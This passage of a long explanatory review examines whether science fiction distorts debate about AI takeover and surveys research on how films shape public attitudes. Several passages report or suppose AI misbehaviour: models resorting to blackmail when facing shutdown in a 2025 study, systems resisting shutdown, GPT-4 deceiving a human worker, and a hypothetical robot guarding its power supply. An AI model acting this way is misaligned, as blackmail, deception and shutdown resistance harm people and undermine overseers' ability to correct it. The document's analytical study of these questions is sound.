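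In *Ex Machina*, Ava deceives the programmer through affection and a face, which misleadingly suggests that a careful examiner could resist her by staying detached. Detachment would be no defence against a program that behaves well only when it detects a test, because such a program doesn't need charm to deceive.

In *Blade Runner*, a policeman distinguishes people from artificial copies, called replicants, by asking upsetting questions and watching the suspect's eyes for involuntary signs of emotion. The test mostly works, but it cannot show that the replicants' wish to live matters less than his own. Philosophers do write about the possible suffering of AI systems, but that is a separate subject from whether AI will take control. The replicants kill several people, but they do not threaten civilisation.

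### Are the researchers telling stories too?

Some sceptics reply that the researchers' own scenarios are fiction. Amanda Gefter's essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) begins with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. Harari said that when OpenAI's GPT-4 could not solve a visual puzzle designed to keep robots off websites, it hired a human online and pretended to have poor eyesight. Researchers had intervened in the experiment, and Gefter, who read the transcripts, judged Harari's version "wildly misleading". Gefter concludes that today's systems show no sign of goals of their own or a will to survive, and that the tales about them are "just stories" or, worse, marketing.

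Gefter also attacks the underlying argument that self-preservation will arise as a subgoal, as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, expects. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist whom Gefter interviewed, belongs to a school that traces all thought to the way living things maintain themselves. A cell has to take in food while keeping itself separate from its surroundings, and it dies if it gets the balance wrong, so things can be good or bad for it. A chatbot has no comparable stake, because its words do not affect whether it continues to exist. In Di Paolo's view, a machine would care about survival only if it had a precarious body of this kind, and survival would then be its main goal. Such a machine would be a poor servant, because it might refuse a task it considered too risky, such as a trip to Mars, and suggest that its owner do it instead.

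Di Paolo may well be right about what it takes to care. The replicants, with their failing bodies and four-year lives, fit his description better than any chatbot does. But the chess robot does not have to care about anything. Ordinary chess programs protect their kings because they would lose otherwise, and a program that could predict the effect of a power cut might protect its power supply for the same reason. Gefter partly concedes this near the end of her essay, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that AI systems with access to someone's bank account could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

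A similar reply applies to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, which argues that AI systems won't have an instinct for self-preservation unless people let them evolve by blind natural selection. It compares today's developers to animal breeders, who decide which animals reproduce and select for obedience. This is a good answer to the worry that AI will inherit an animal's fear of death, but it doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which involves neither evolution nor instinct. The comparison with breeding does support Thorstad's point that developers have some control over what a system values.

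In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that people who worry about AI have no standard argument or single text for critics to answer. Their company, Mechanize, is a target of such worries. The complaint describes the movement fairly, but Carlsmith's premises are specific enough for Thorstad to dispute two of them without disputing the rest.

The sceptics' broadest evidence is *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the academic literature on AI and existential risk. The three reviewers searched two large scholarly databases in September 2024 and found 233 publications. They removed duplicates and papers that barely touched on the subject, and at least two of them read each of the 81 that remained.

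Much of what Bareis and colleagues found resembles science fiction. Many of the papers tied the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar states without showing how a machine would acquire them. One peer-reviewed paper assumed that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its "own mortality", which is also HAL's predicament. Other authors described a sudden leap to superintelligence, or calculated probabilities for events that nobody knows how to predict. Almost none discussed the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that any future AI would depend on. Bareis and colleagues call these futures "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have instead of the real ones.

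That verdict is too sweeping for the evidence. The review shows that many authors argue badly, and its criticism applies to anyone who relies on machine consciousness to explain a takeover. But a weak paper about a danger does not make the danger less likely, and the chess robot's reasoning does not depend on consciousness. The reviewers write "many" and "a considerable proportion" without giving counts, so readers cannot tell how much of the literature avoids these faults. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some views, especially critical ones.

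The best reply to all these sceptics is that people can examine both the argument and the behaviour of AI systems without mentioning a film. Thorstad and Tarsney examine the argument this way and reach different conclusions, by reasoning that anyone can check. As for behaviour, an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) says that the standard response to warnings used to be "science fiction", but that AI systems now disobey instructions and resist shutdown. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) likewise describes rogue AI as the stuff of science fiction "until recently".

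In a well-known study published in June 2025, Anthropic put language models in fictional situations where they faced shutdown, and in some conditions the models resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. chorrocks objects in *Virtual Intelligence and the Will to Survive* that the models may only have been completing a familiar pattern, since their training text is full of stories about computers that refuse to die. If so, the films have helped to produce the behaviour that people now cite as evidence that the films were right. A model that did this in a real office would still be committing blackmail, but the behaviour would be weaker evidence for instrumental convergence, which predicts that even a machine that had never read a story would resist shutdown.

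### Can a film be evidence?

Yudkowsky uses the term "generalising from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating a story as a report of real events. People who make this mistake know that Skynet is invented, but they still object to a plan for advanced AI by asking whether the same thing led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as though the film were a historical precedent.

Stories are bad precedents partly because a writer has to settle every detail, and each extra detail makes a forecast less likely to come true. If a plot depends on five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance that all five happen is about 3%. The same arithmetic applies to researchers' scenarios. If each of Carlsmith's six premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe would be about 26%, which is still alarming.

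Writers also choose details that entertain, which leads people to overrate scenarios that would make a good plot. Bostrom called this *good-story bias* in the 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. One of Bostrom's examples was humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and no successor. This may be much more probable than a heroic victory over robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch, so films rarely show it and people come to think it far-fetched. To correct for the bias, Bostrom suggested treating boring scenarios as more probable and dramatic ones as less probable. Applied to AI, this makes a long war with robots seem less likely, and a quick defeat or a slow, tedious loss of control more likely. The correction does not lower the estimate of total risk, and Bostrom thought it might raise it.

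Someone could still argue that a warning is less believable because there is already a film about it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows what this would require. Take a person who thinks there is a 10% chance that some AI danger is real, and who then learns of a film about it. Suppose there was a 90% chance that a studio would make the film if the danger was real, and the same chance if it was not, since studios choose plots that sell tickets. The new probability is

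(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.90 = 10%

If a film is equally likely to exist whether or not the danger it shows is real, a person learns nothing about the danger from the film's existence. This is true whether that likelihood is 50% or 5%.

It is reasonable to assume that a film about an AI danger is equally likely to be made whether the danger is real or imaginary. Čapek put a robot revolt on stage before anyone had built an electronic computer, so his plot cannot have been a response to evidence about AI. Anyone who uses the film to dismiss the warning has to assume that studios prefer imaginary dangers. If a film had a 90% chance of being made about an imaginary danger and a 60% chance about a real one, a 10% estimate that the danger is real would fall to about 7%. Skluug holds instead that people write these stories because the danger is plausible. Swapping the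 two figures would raise the 10% to about 14%, so even generous assumptions in either direction hardly change the estimate.

Fiction can weaken a warning indirectly. If researchers had grown up watching *The Terminator* and would have warned of danger whatever the facts, a listener would learn no more from their warning than from the film. The listener's estimate would return to 10%, with no reason to go lower, and they would have to look at the researchers' arguments and experiments instead.

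An experiment can change the estimate much more. Suppose a model resists shutdown in a test, and that this has a 60% chance of happening if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it is not. The probability that the danger is real then rises from 10% to 25%. But if the model might be copying stories from its training text, resistance is more likely even when the danger is not real. If that chance is 50% instead of 20%, the probability rises only to about 12%. Resistance could be stronger evidence if researchers tested models in situations that no popular story has covered.

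## Does watching science fiction change what people think of AI?

Even a film that is worthless as evidence can change what its viewers believe. In a book passage quoted by ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence think tank, the military technology expert Paul Scharre is struck by how much the *Terminator* films influence debate about autonomous weapons. These weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. Scharre asks whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the films.

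Researchers have studied questions like this with surveys and experiments, mostly in the United States, and have found little effect of science fiction on the public as a whole. They did find effects among keen fans, and among people who saw a film image with a text that suggested how to interpret it.

### The words "killer robots"

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and critics have accused the campaigners of using the phrase to scare the public. The accusation holds only if people fear "killer robots" more than "autonomous weapons". Soon after the campaign's launch in 2013, the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 US citizens and reported the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. In one question, half of the respondents read dry military language and the rest read about "lethal robots", while in another,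 half read "autonomous weapons" and half read "killer robots".

Most people opposed the weapons, nearly 40% of them "strongly", and the wording made almost no difference. But with 500 people in each group, chance can produce gaps of up to about six percentage points, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect. A reader of the blog suggested that the phrase might instead make the subject easy to belittle. Carpenter's figures show no sign of that either, though the questions measured opposition to the weapons, not how seriously people took the campaign.

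Carpenter and Kevin Young followed this with a more thorough experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2018 and described on the website Good Authority. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and television series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. The order matters because someone who has just ticked a film about killer robots probably still has it in mind when asked about weapons, an effect psychologists call priming. Young and Carpenter again varied the label.

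Neither the label nor the priming had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But the keenest viewers of science fiction, unlike other respondents, were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their fears in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction, and most gave philosophical, moral or tactical reasons. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans oppose the weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves.

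The result for priming is more trustworthy than the result for viewing. Half the sample, chosen at random, saw the film questions first, so the two halves should have been similar in age, politics and temperament, apart from chance differences. If their answers had differed widely, the order of the questions would have been the only plausible cause. But people choose how much science fiction they watch, and whatever led them to it may also have shaped their opinion of weapons. For example, someone who already distrusts machines may enjoy films in which machines go wrong.

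An invented example shows how this self-selection can mislead. Suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women support a new technology, regardless of what they watch, and that 60% of men but only 30% of women are science fiction fans. In a group of 500 men and 500 women, 240 of the 450 fans would support the technology, or 53%, as would 260 of the other 550 people, or 47%. Science fiction would appear to have raised support by six points even though it had no effect. Researchers can correct for gender by comparing men with men and women with women, but they can only correct for characteristics they have measured, and few surveys measure how people felt about machines before they saw their first science fiction film.

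The reaction of the primed fans is harder to classify. The order of the questions was random, so the reminder probably did make fans more opposed, but that doesn't show that films created the opposition. A reminder can bring up an opinion that someone holds for other reasons. A sample of 1,000 also includes few heavy viewers, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

In a reply to Carpenter, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz pointed out that Americans' support for autonomous weapons rises when researchers present them as more necessary. Giving the weapons a frightening name, by contrast, did not change opinion.

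### Are fans more afraid or more enthusiastic?

Some of the evidence that science fiction frightens people comes from the Chapman Survey of American Fears. In May 2015, 1,541 adults from a nationally representative panel rated their fear of robots that make their own decisions, robots that replace workers, artificial intelligence, and people trusting AI to do work. About 26% were afraid or very afraid. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid, even after researchers allowed for sex, age, education, income and employment.

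Viewing had an extremely weak relationship with fear of robots and AI. The correlation was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and viewing accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in fear. Fear of loneliness was much more strongly correlated with fear of robots and AI, at 0.25. The question about viewing also grouped science fiction with fantasy, superheroes, vampires and zombies, so someone who watched many vampire romances but no science fiction would have counted as a heavy viewer.

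A survey taken once cannot show whether the viewing or the opinion came first. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. They scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, based on questions about developing it, paying for research with public money and banning it. The earlier scores let them check whether heavy viewers of science fiction changed their minds in a different direction from people who rarely watched it.

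They found no such difference. Viewing was unrelated both to support for AI in March and to the change in support afterwards. But people who followed technology news almost every day moved about 0.3 points further in favour of AI than people who seldom did.

Science fiction made a difference only in combination with following technology news or talking about technology. Among people who regularly followed technology news, keen viewers of science fiction ended with an estimated score of 2.89 and non-viewers with 2.30. Among people who never followed it, keen viewers and non-viewers ended almost level, at 2.40 and 2.33 respectively. Conversation had the opposite effect. Keen viewers who regularly talked about technology with family, friends or colleagues ended at 1.77, compared with 2.65 for those who never did.

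Someone could therefore quote this study to show that science fiction wins people over to AI or that it turns them against it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that fans learned from news about AI, which was mostly favourable at the time, to regard the menacing machines as far-fetched. They think the menacing machines came up more often in conversation because they are more dramatic. Both explanations are guesses, since nobody asked the respondents which films they had watched or what they had said about them. The estimates also describe people at the extremes, who were probably few, and all the combinations together explained less than one percentage point of the variation in support. And 2020 was an odd year to measure changes of mind, because the first interviews took place just as the pandemic was closing much of the United States.

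In a more recent survey, from February 2024, the survey company Qualtrics asked 1,015 American adults about two speculative technologies, uploading a human mind to a computer and making other planets habitable. People who watched more science fiction were more in favour of both. On a scale from 0 to 4, support for mind uploading was almost a full point higher among people who watched nearly every day than among those who rarely watched. Yet the television series *Black Mirror* has shown an uploaded mind being electrocuted again and again. A single survey cannot show whether a frightening story can make a technology attractive or whether people who are already attracted to new technologies watch more science fiction.

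### A picture of Skynet

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who sees what. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) ran one as part of the March 2020 survey, with the same 1,936 people, and reported it in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both, and some read neither.

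Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures. One group saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's assistant Siri, and another saw two friendly-looking robots. A third saw Ultron, the murderous AI of an *Avengers* film, and Skynet's logo with a Terminator. The rest saw no picture.

The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but the texts had a small one. Support was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful text and 2.41 among those who read the threatening one. The pictures did matter when combined with a text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the everyday assistants with the hopeful text, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with the threatening text. These were the extremes of sixteen groups of about 120 people each, so the gap probably overstates the effect.

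A picture of a Terminator may therefore strengthen a written warning but not work as a warning on its own. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people who know little about AI could not tell what to conclude from the pictures without a hint from the text.

### A whole film

Watching a film is very different from looking at a picture for a few seconds, so in *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two full-length films from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the control film, three journalists go to interview the inventor of a time machine. The 56 students in the analysis answered questions immediately after the film and again about two weeks later.

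*Robot and Frank* gave its viewers a clearer idea of robots that care for the elderly. On a scale from 1 to 5, they scored a full point higher for clarity than the control group, and the difference hardly shrank in two weeks. That is impressive for a single viewing but not surprising, because one of the statements the students rated was that they could name several chores such a robot could help with, and they had just watched a film that showed one at work.

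They scored 0.16 points higher than the control group on willingness to use such a robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few students, the film's true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance of new technology, because they found an indirect path. Students with a clearer idea of the robots were more likely to feel that using them fit their principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use them. But random assignment supports only the step from the film to the clearer idea. The later steps are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. A student who is willing to leave a grandparent with a robot will naturally say that using robots fits his principles, whichever film he saw. Appel and colleagues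 also acknowledge that a clear idea of a technology can put people off it.

They thought a film about the dangers of human hubris might have had less favourable results. Their study therefore cannot settle how *The Terminator* affects its audience. To find out, researchers would have to show people a film about a rogue AI and question them about AI weeks or, preferably, years later.

### Do people believe what they see?

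Viewers of the same film can disagree about whether the future it shows is realistic. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) began *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* with focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, who watched clips from *Terminator 2* and other films. Only one participant thought a doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the films. They imagined an AI "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another" that would destroy the world by accident while optimising some product. This scenario is much closer to Omohundro's chess robot than to anything in the clips.

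In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 Americans, with quotas for age, education and gender. About 19% thought AI could take over the world, and 51% thought it could replace human jobs. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think a takeover was possible. Most respondents had several sources, however, so the survey did not compare people who knew AI only from films with people who had never seen one.

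Believing that the films were realistic seemed to matter more than exposure to them. Nader and colleagues report that people who found AI in entertainment realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover. This figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than the percentages do. 24% of the people who found the portrayals realistic believed that AI could take over the world, compared with 19% of those who did not. Nader and colleagues call the link statistically significant, but a gap of that size between groups of 455 and 175 people could easily be due to chance.

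The differences were larger on questions that had little to do with fear. Excluding neutral respondents, 83% of people who found the portrayals realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who did not. People who found the portrayals realistic were also much more likely to imagine feeling affection for an AI, and less likely to think that AI could take people's jobs or spy on them.

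This is less surprising given that respondents also thought of helpful machines. When they chose images of AI from a list, 647 picked helpful robots and 527 picked killer robots. Nearly half called the AI in the *Terminator* films unrealistic, and about a third called it realistic. As with viewing, causation could also run the other way, because people who already expect a lot from AI have more reason to find a film about it realistic.

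### Robots before ChatGPT

If people had learned about AI from films, we would expect them to describe it as a robot, and many did. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed 1,078 people in the UK and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible account of computers that think, learn or make decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. The table compares their answers with those in the two American surveys of 2020.

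| Survey | Question | Mentioned robots | Mentioned fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave and colleagues, UK | How would you describe AI to a friend? | 25% | 2% |
| Brewer and colleagues, US | What is the first thing that comes to mind? | 29% | 11% |
| Nader and colleagues, US | Describe AI in one word | 37% | At most 11% |

Some of the variation must come from the questions. "Robot" is an obvious answer for someone asked for one word, while someone explaining AI to a friend in a sentence has room to mention learning or decisions. Answering "robot" doesn't necessarily show a film's influence, because the person may be thinking of robots in a car factory. According to *What Is Behind the Buzzword for Experts and Laymen*, people in Poland also most often gave a humanoid robot as an example of AI, along with an advanced computer and a self-driving car.

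Few people in either survey named a film. Only 14 people in the UK survey mentioned fiction, two of whom named *The Terminator*. Cave and colleagues consider 14 too few to draw conclusions from. In the survey by Brewer and colleagues, 35 people, or about 2%, named *The Terminator* or Skynet. Respondents who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than the others.

The idea behind the films was far better known than these figures suggest. In the UK survey, 44% had heard that AI might make computers more powerful than people, and 30% thought this likely, while 16% thought it unlikely. But Cave and colleagues asked only whether people had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, so their results don't show how many got it from a film.

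### Chatbots after ChatGPT

Most of this evidence predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which gave people an obvious example of AI without a body. *Does “distance lend enchantment”?* reports on three American focus groups about deepfakes, in which ChatGPT was the example of AI that stood out most. One participant said, "It's everywhere today". The groups were too small to show how many people have stopped thinking of robots, but they suggest that the surveys of 2019 and 2020 are a poor guide to what people picture now.

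The older images have not disappeared. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a member of a focus group on AI in health care recalled first learning of AI from Arnold Schwarzenegger's films and getting the impression of "a fantasy world". The films had made AI seem unreal to this person, an effect that a survey measuring only fear or support would miss.

Another approach is to ask people whether science fiction has influenced them. Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) did this for *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* in January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Of their 121 respondents, 113 said that science fiction had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, including 16 who said it had influenced them extremely. The respondents were far from typical, since a third had doctorates and Santos and colleagues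 found them through science fiction and AI forums on Reddit and through their own contacts. People also often misjudge where their opinions came from, and someone who has seen *The Matrix* five times may assume that it influenced them.

In April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues ran an experiment with 220 participants, some of whom had a short conversation with a chatbot. The conversation did not change their feelings about AI in general (*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*). If talking to a real AI has so little effect on people's wider views, it is not surprising that a glimpse of a fictional one has little effect too.

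*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compares surveys from 2024 and 2025 and finds that Americans' views of AI science and scientists did not improve, although more people had started using AI. Respondents worried most about unintended consequences, a theme closer to "The Monkey's Paw" than to *The Terminator*. The study does not establish whether the media contributed to these views.

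### Why the results differ

Pintér (2026) reviews the research and concludes that science fiction gives people a frame of reference for AI and robots, but that its influence on the public is "not linear" and depends strongly on context. That is fair, but "depends on context" can describe either a real pattern or inconsistent results.

Some of the findings only seem inconsistent, because the researchers measured different attitudes: opposition to autonomous weapons, fear of robots, support for AI research and willingness to use a robot carer. A person can oppose robot soldiers and still want a robot nurse. The researchers also differed in what they counted as science fiction. *Robot and Frank* presents one kind of machine in one way, whereas a year of watching the whole genre may include Skynet, R2-D2 and *Black Mirror*. Their effects could cancel out, leaving an average close to zero even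 if each had influenced somebody.

The results may also reflect a real pattern, in which films have little effect until a question, a conversation or an article brings them to mind. Young and Carpenter found that fans became more opposed to autonomous weapons when questions reminded them of the films. In the study by Brewer and colleagues, fans turned against AI if they often talked about technology. The pictures of Skynet and Ultron were associated with low support only when people read a threatening text beside them. If the pattern is real, journalists and campaigners who mention *The Terminator* may influence opinion more than the people who made it.

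Nobody designed these studies to test that idea, however, and researchers who examine enough subgroups will probably find an effect by chance. Ten independent tests for effects that do not exist, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have about a 40% chance of producing at least one "significant" result.

None of these studies can answer Scharre's question about a world without the *Terminator* films. An experimenter can compare people who have just thought about killer robots with people who have not, but most people in both groups have known about the Terminator for years. If the films had made every American slightly more afraid of machines, both groups would be equally afraid and the experiment would show no effect. A proper comparison would need people who grew up without such films or the jokes, headlines and pictures that refer to them. Japan, where fictional robots are friendlier,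 is the usual candidate, but it differs from the United States in too many other ways to attribute a difference in attitudes to fiction. The experiments are therefore evidence against the claim that a label or a picture frightens the public, but they provide little evidence about whether forty years of films have done so.

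## Do films about machine takeover crowd out other futures and present harms?

Most of the surveys and experiments measured whether people fear or support AI, but films could also limit which outcomes people consider. Someone who knows a dozen stories about machines taking over, and none in which AI improves society, may find it hard to picture anything else and may overlook less dramatic harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions.

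The best evidence on which AI futures people can picture comes from *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026), which reports on interviews with 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23. Half of the interviews took place between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half, with different students, between October 2024 and February 2025. To find people without expert knowledge, Vicsek and Pinter excluded students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and anyone who worked in computing. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

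### Imagining and expecting

The interviewers asked each student to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. They asked separately what the student thought would really happen. A single question about the future would have mixed up what students could imagine with what they expected. A student who answered it with a war against robots might be predicting one or just mentioning the most vivid thing that came to mind.

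Earlier researchers defended film audiences by showing that most people don't mistake films for forecasts. Vicsek and Pinter largely agree, but point out that people who disbelieve every takeover story may still have no other picture of a future with AI.

### The imagination gap

The students found bad futures easy to describe. They talked about uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and many named *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. One pictured everything in flames and humans fighting robots, then added that this probably came from a film whose title he didn't know.

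The students' descriptions of good futures were mostly brief and vague. One student said that healthcare and education "would be much better" and that every country would be safer. The most common theme was an easier life, with robots that cook and clean and houses that respond to spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to hopeful science fiction (*Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*). Some students borrowed pleasant scenes from early in films, before things go wrong.

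More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about. Some who chose the good future, such as the student who said it felt "safer" to imagine, may have been expressing a hope.

People can describe bad AI futures in detail but good ones only vaguely, a difference Vicsek and Pinter call the *imagination gap*. They attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures. The students were willing to imagine something better, and a few asked for films that would help them, but the films they knew gave them plots and characters for disasters.

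The interviews are better evidence that these students had such a gap than that films caused it. Disasters may be easier to describe than happy societies on any subject, because something happens in them. One student said that a bad future has "more potential for drama". The interviewers did not ask about good and bad futures for medicine or farming, so it is unclear how much of the gap is specific to AI. If the students had found good futures for farming just as hard to describe, a shortage of optimistic films about AI would not explain the gap.

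Vicsek and Pinter also argue that people can hardly campaign for a desirable future they cannot describe, which reduces the politics of AI to preventing harm. That is plausible, but the interviews did not test it, and preventing harm is a large part of what people want from politics.

### Films as shorthand

Of the 60 students, 50 mentioned science fiction before the interviewer brought it up. Only 2% mentioned fiction in the British survey, where respondents just had to describe AI to a friend. The Hungarian interviewers talked to each student for 30 to 60 minutes and asked for a very negative future, in a question that mentioned robots. People may turn to films when asked to imagine a catastrophe, even if they don't generally think of AI as science fiction.

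About a third of the students used a title as shorthand. When asked to describe a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" The interviewer no doubt understood the reference, but it is unclear whether the student was thinking of the war, the captivity or the simulation.

Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it unprompted. Vicsek and Pinter take this as a sign that people may draw on the genre without noticing. But the same counts imply that 43 of the other 52 students (83%) also mentioned it, a rate close to the 88% among those who denied any influence. Mentioning a film is therefore weak evidence that it shaped someone's views. A person can use *The Terminator* to explain a worry they would have had without it.

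Some students had picked up the plots without watching the films. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Another, who never watched science fiction, knew about machine takeovers from other people and from jokes on the internet. Surveys that compare keen viewers with non-viewers, such as the one by Brewer and colleagues, would miss this second-hand influence.

### A takeover, but not yet

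When the interviewers asked what would really happen, most students said the films exaggerate something true. Only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The typical student rejected the idea of a war with robots but thought a milder version of the problem, such as people depending too much on machines, could be real.

Many of the students also put the danger far in the future, typically 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter call this *temporal distancing*, which lets a person accept that a takeover is possible without feeling a need to act. They cite psychological research in which distant threats motivate people less, but they did not measure whether the students who chose the latest dates cared least about controlling AI. The interviewers had asked about the next 50 to 100 years, which may have encouraged distant dates, but the students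 went well beyond that range.

People who think a takeover is far off are easier to persuade than people who don't believe it will happen. Joe Carlsmith's case for existential risk covers the period before 2070, so a student who expects a takeover in 2150 may disagree with him mainly about timing, and fast progress could change that student's mind. Some of the students said that AI's recent development had made the films seem more realistic.

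A few students, however, became more positive about AI because they found the films so unfairly negative. Vicsek and Pinter call this a "boomerang effect". If many people react like this, it would help explain why surveys find so little effect on average.

### After ChatGPT

Many of the students interviewed in 2021 and 2022 had never used an advanced AI system. Several had tried only assistants such as Siri, which they didn't regard as real AI, so they relied heavily on fiction. By the second round, many students had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by machines. The earlier students often assumed that AI would not produce real art for the foreseeable future, but some later ones worried that it was already taking over artists' work.

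After using AI, some students thought that such fluent chatbots made the films more plausible, while others thought the experience showed how much the films exaggerate. Using AI changed their utopias little. A student in 2021 imagined a house full of devices like robot vacuum cleaners, and a student in 2024 imagined robots washing the dishes.

Takeover films were presumably just as familiar in 2024 as in 2021, yet the later students paid more attention to present harms. That is some evidence against the idea that the films stop people from noticing such harms, but it is not strong, because the two groups were different people and the news about AI had also changed.

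Sixty students from one city cannot represent Hungary or the public in general. They were young, educated and not technical, and Vicsek and Pinter note that older people may be more afraid of AI and have probably seen fewer dystopian stories. The Hungarian setting may matter less, since audiences there mostly watch Hollywood science fiction and no student mentioned a Hungarian work. Long interviews are a good way to find out how people reason about a subject, but finding out how many people reason that way would take a large random sample.

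### Fears that owed little to fiction

Vicsek and Pinter borrowed the idea of shorthand from British research on other technologies. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008, *Science fiction fears?*) ran 20 focus groups with 133 people in England and Wales. The groups discussed genetically modified (GM) crops, stem cell research and cloning, and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). At the time, scientists and policymakers often blamed fiction for public unease about these technologies, and "Frankenstein foods" was the standard example.

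The participants named more than 40 books and films, but mostly as illustrations. To justify a worry, they turned to real events, such as the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide, the spread of mad cow disease and the invention of the nuclear bomb. Some used fiction to make fun of a fear. One woman said the term "Frankenfoods" made her laugh because it suggested monster carrots chasing people down the street.

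Only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members had never heard of stem cell research and guessed that it involved plant stems. They had concluded from films that a human clone would be the same age as the original and would even blink at the same time. After the facilitator explained the science, they decided that the films had misled them and said that scientists ought to educate people like them. Like the Hungarian students before ChatGPT, they had relied on fiction because they had few other sources of information.

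Hughes and Kitzinger also counted references to fiction in six months of British press coverage. The table shows those figures alongside what happened in the groups.

| Technology | Press articles that mentioned fiction | Role of fiction in the groups | Concern in the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | Often the first source people recalled, sometimes the only one | Lowest |
| Human genetics and cloning | 13% | Many titles, but news was the main source | In between |
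| GM crops | 9% | Almost none, even when prompted | Highest |

If films were the main cause of people's fears, the last column would show the opposite pattern. People disliked GM crops because they distrusted the companies behind them, cared about what they ate and felt nobody had consulted them. Three technologies are too few to show that fiction calms people, and GM food affected their daily lives more directly than nanotechnology did. But GM crops show that people can turn against a technology even when fiction has hardly influenced them.

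The groups also believed fiction's hopeful predictions more readily than its frightening ones. Several people pointed out that the flip phones in *Star Trek* had become real, and some looked forward to self-parking cars, but they found the murderous nanobots ridiculous. The Hungarian students likewise thought household robots achievable and a takeover unlikely, although they could describe the takeover in far more detail. People therefore don't necessarily expect the future they describe most vividly.

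### The charge of distraction

Another complaint about takeover stories, for which Vicsek and Pinter cite Hermann (2021), is that they divert attention from harms AI is already causing, such as bias, job losses and misinformation. Hermann's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* explains why films are a poor guide to those harms. Science fiction is drama for a human audience and does not try to assess technology, so writers often make AI human-like or autonomous. A faulty credit-scoring program is harder to turn into a villain.

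*Strong and weak AI narratives* (Bory, Natale and Katzenbach, 2024) provides terms for this complaint. *Strong AI narratives* are stories that give machines human or superhuman faculties, such as consciousness or general intelligence. *Weak AI narratives* describe what existing systems do, such as translating text or recognising faces. The terms come from an old distinction between AI that would match the whole human mind and AI built for one kind of task, so a "weak" narrative can still be important.

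Both strong and weak narratives can be fictional or about real life. The thriller *Kimi* (2022) tells a weak narrative about voice assistants and surveillance. That year Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told a strong one about real life when he announced that LaMDA, a language model he was testing, was sentient. Google denied the claim and fired him.

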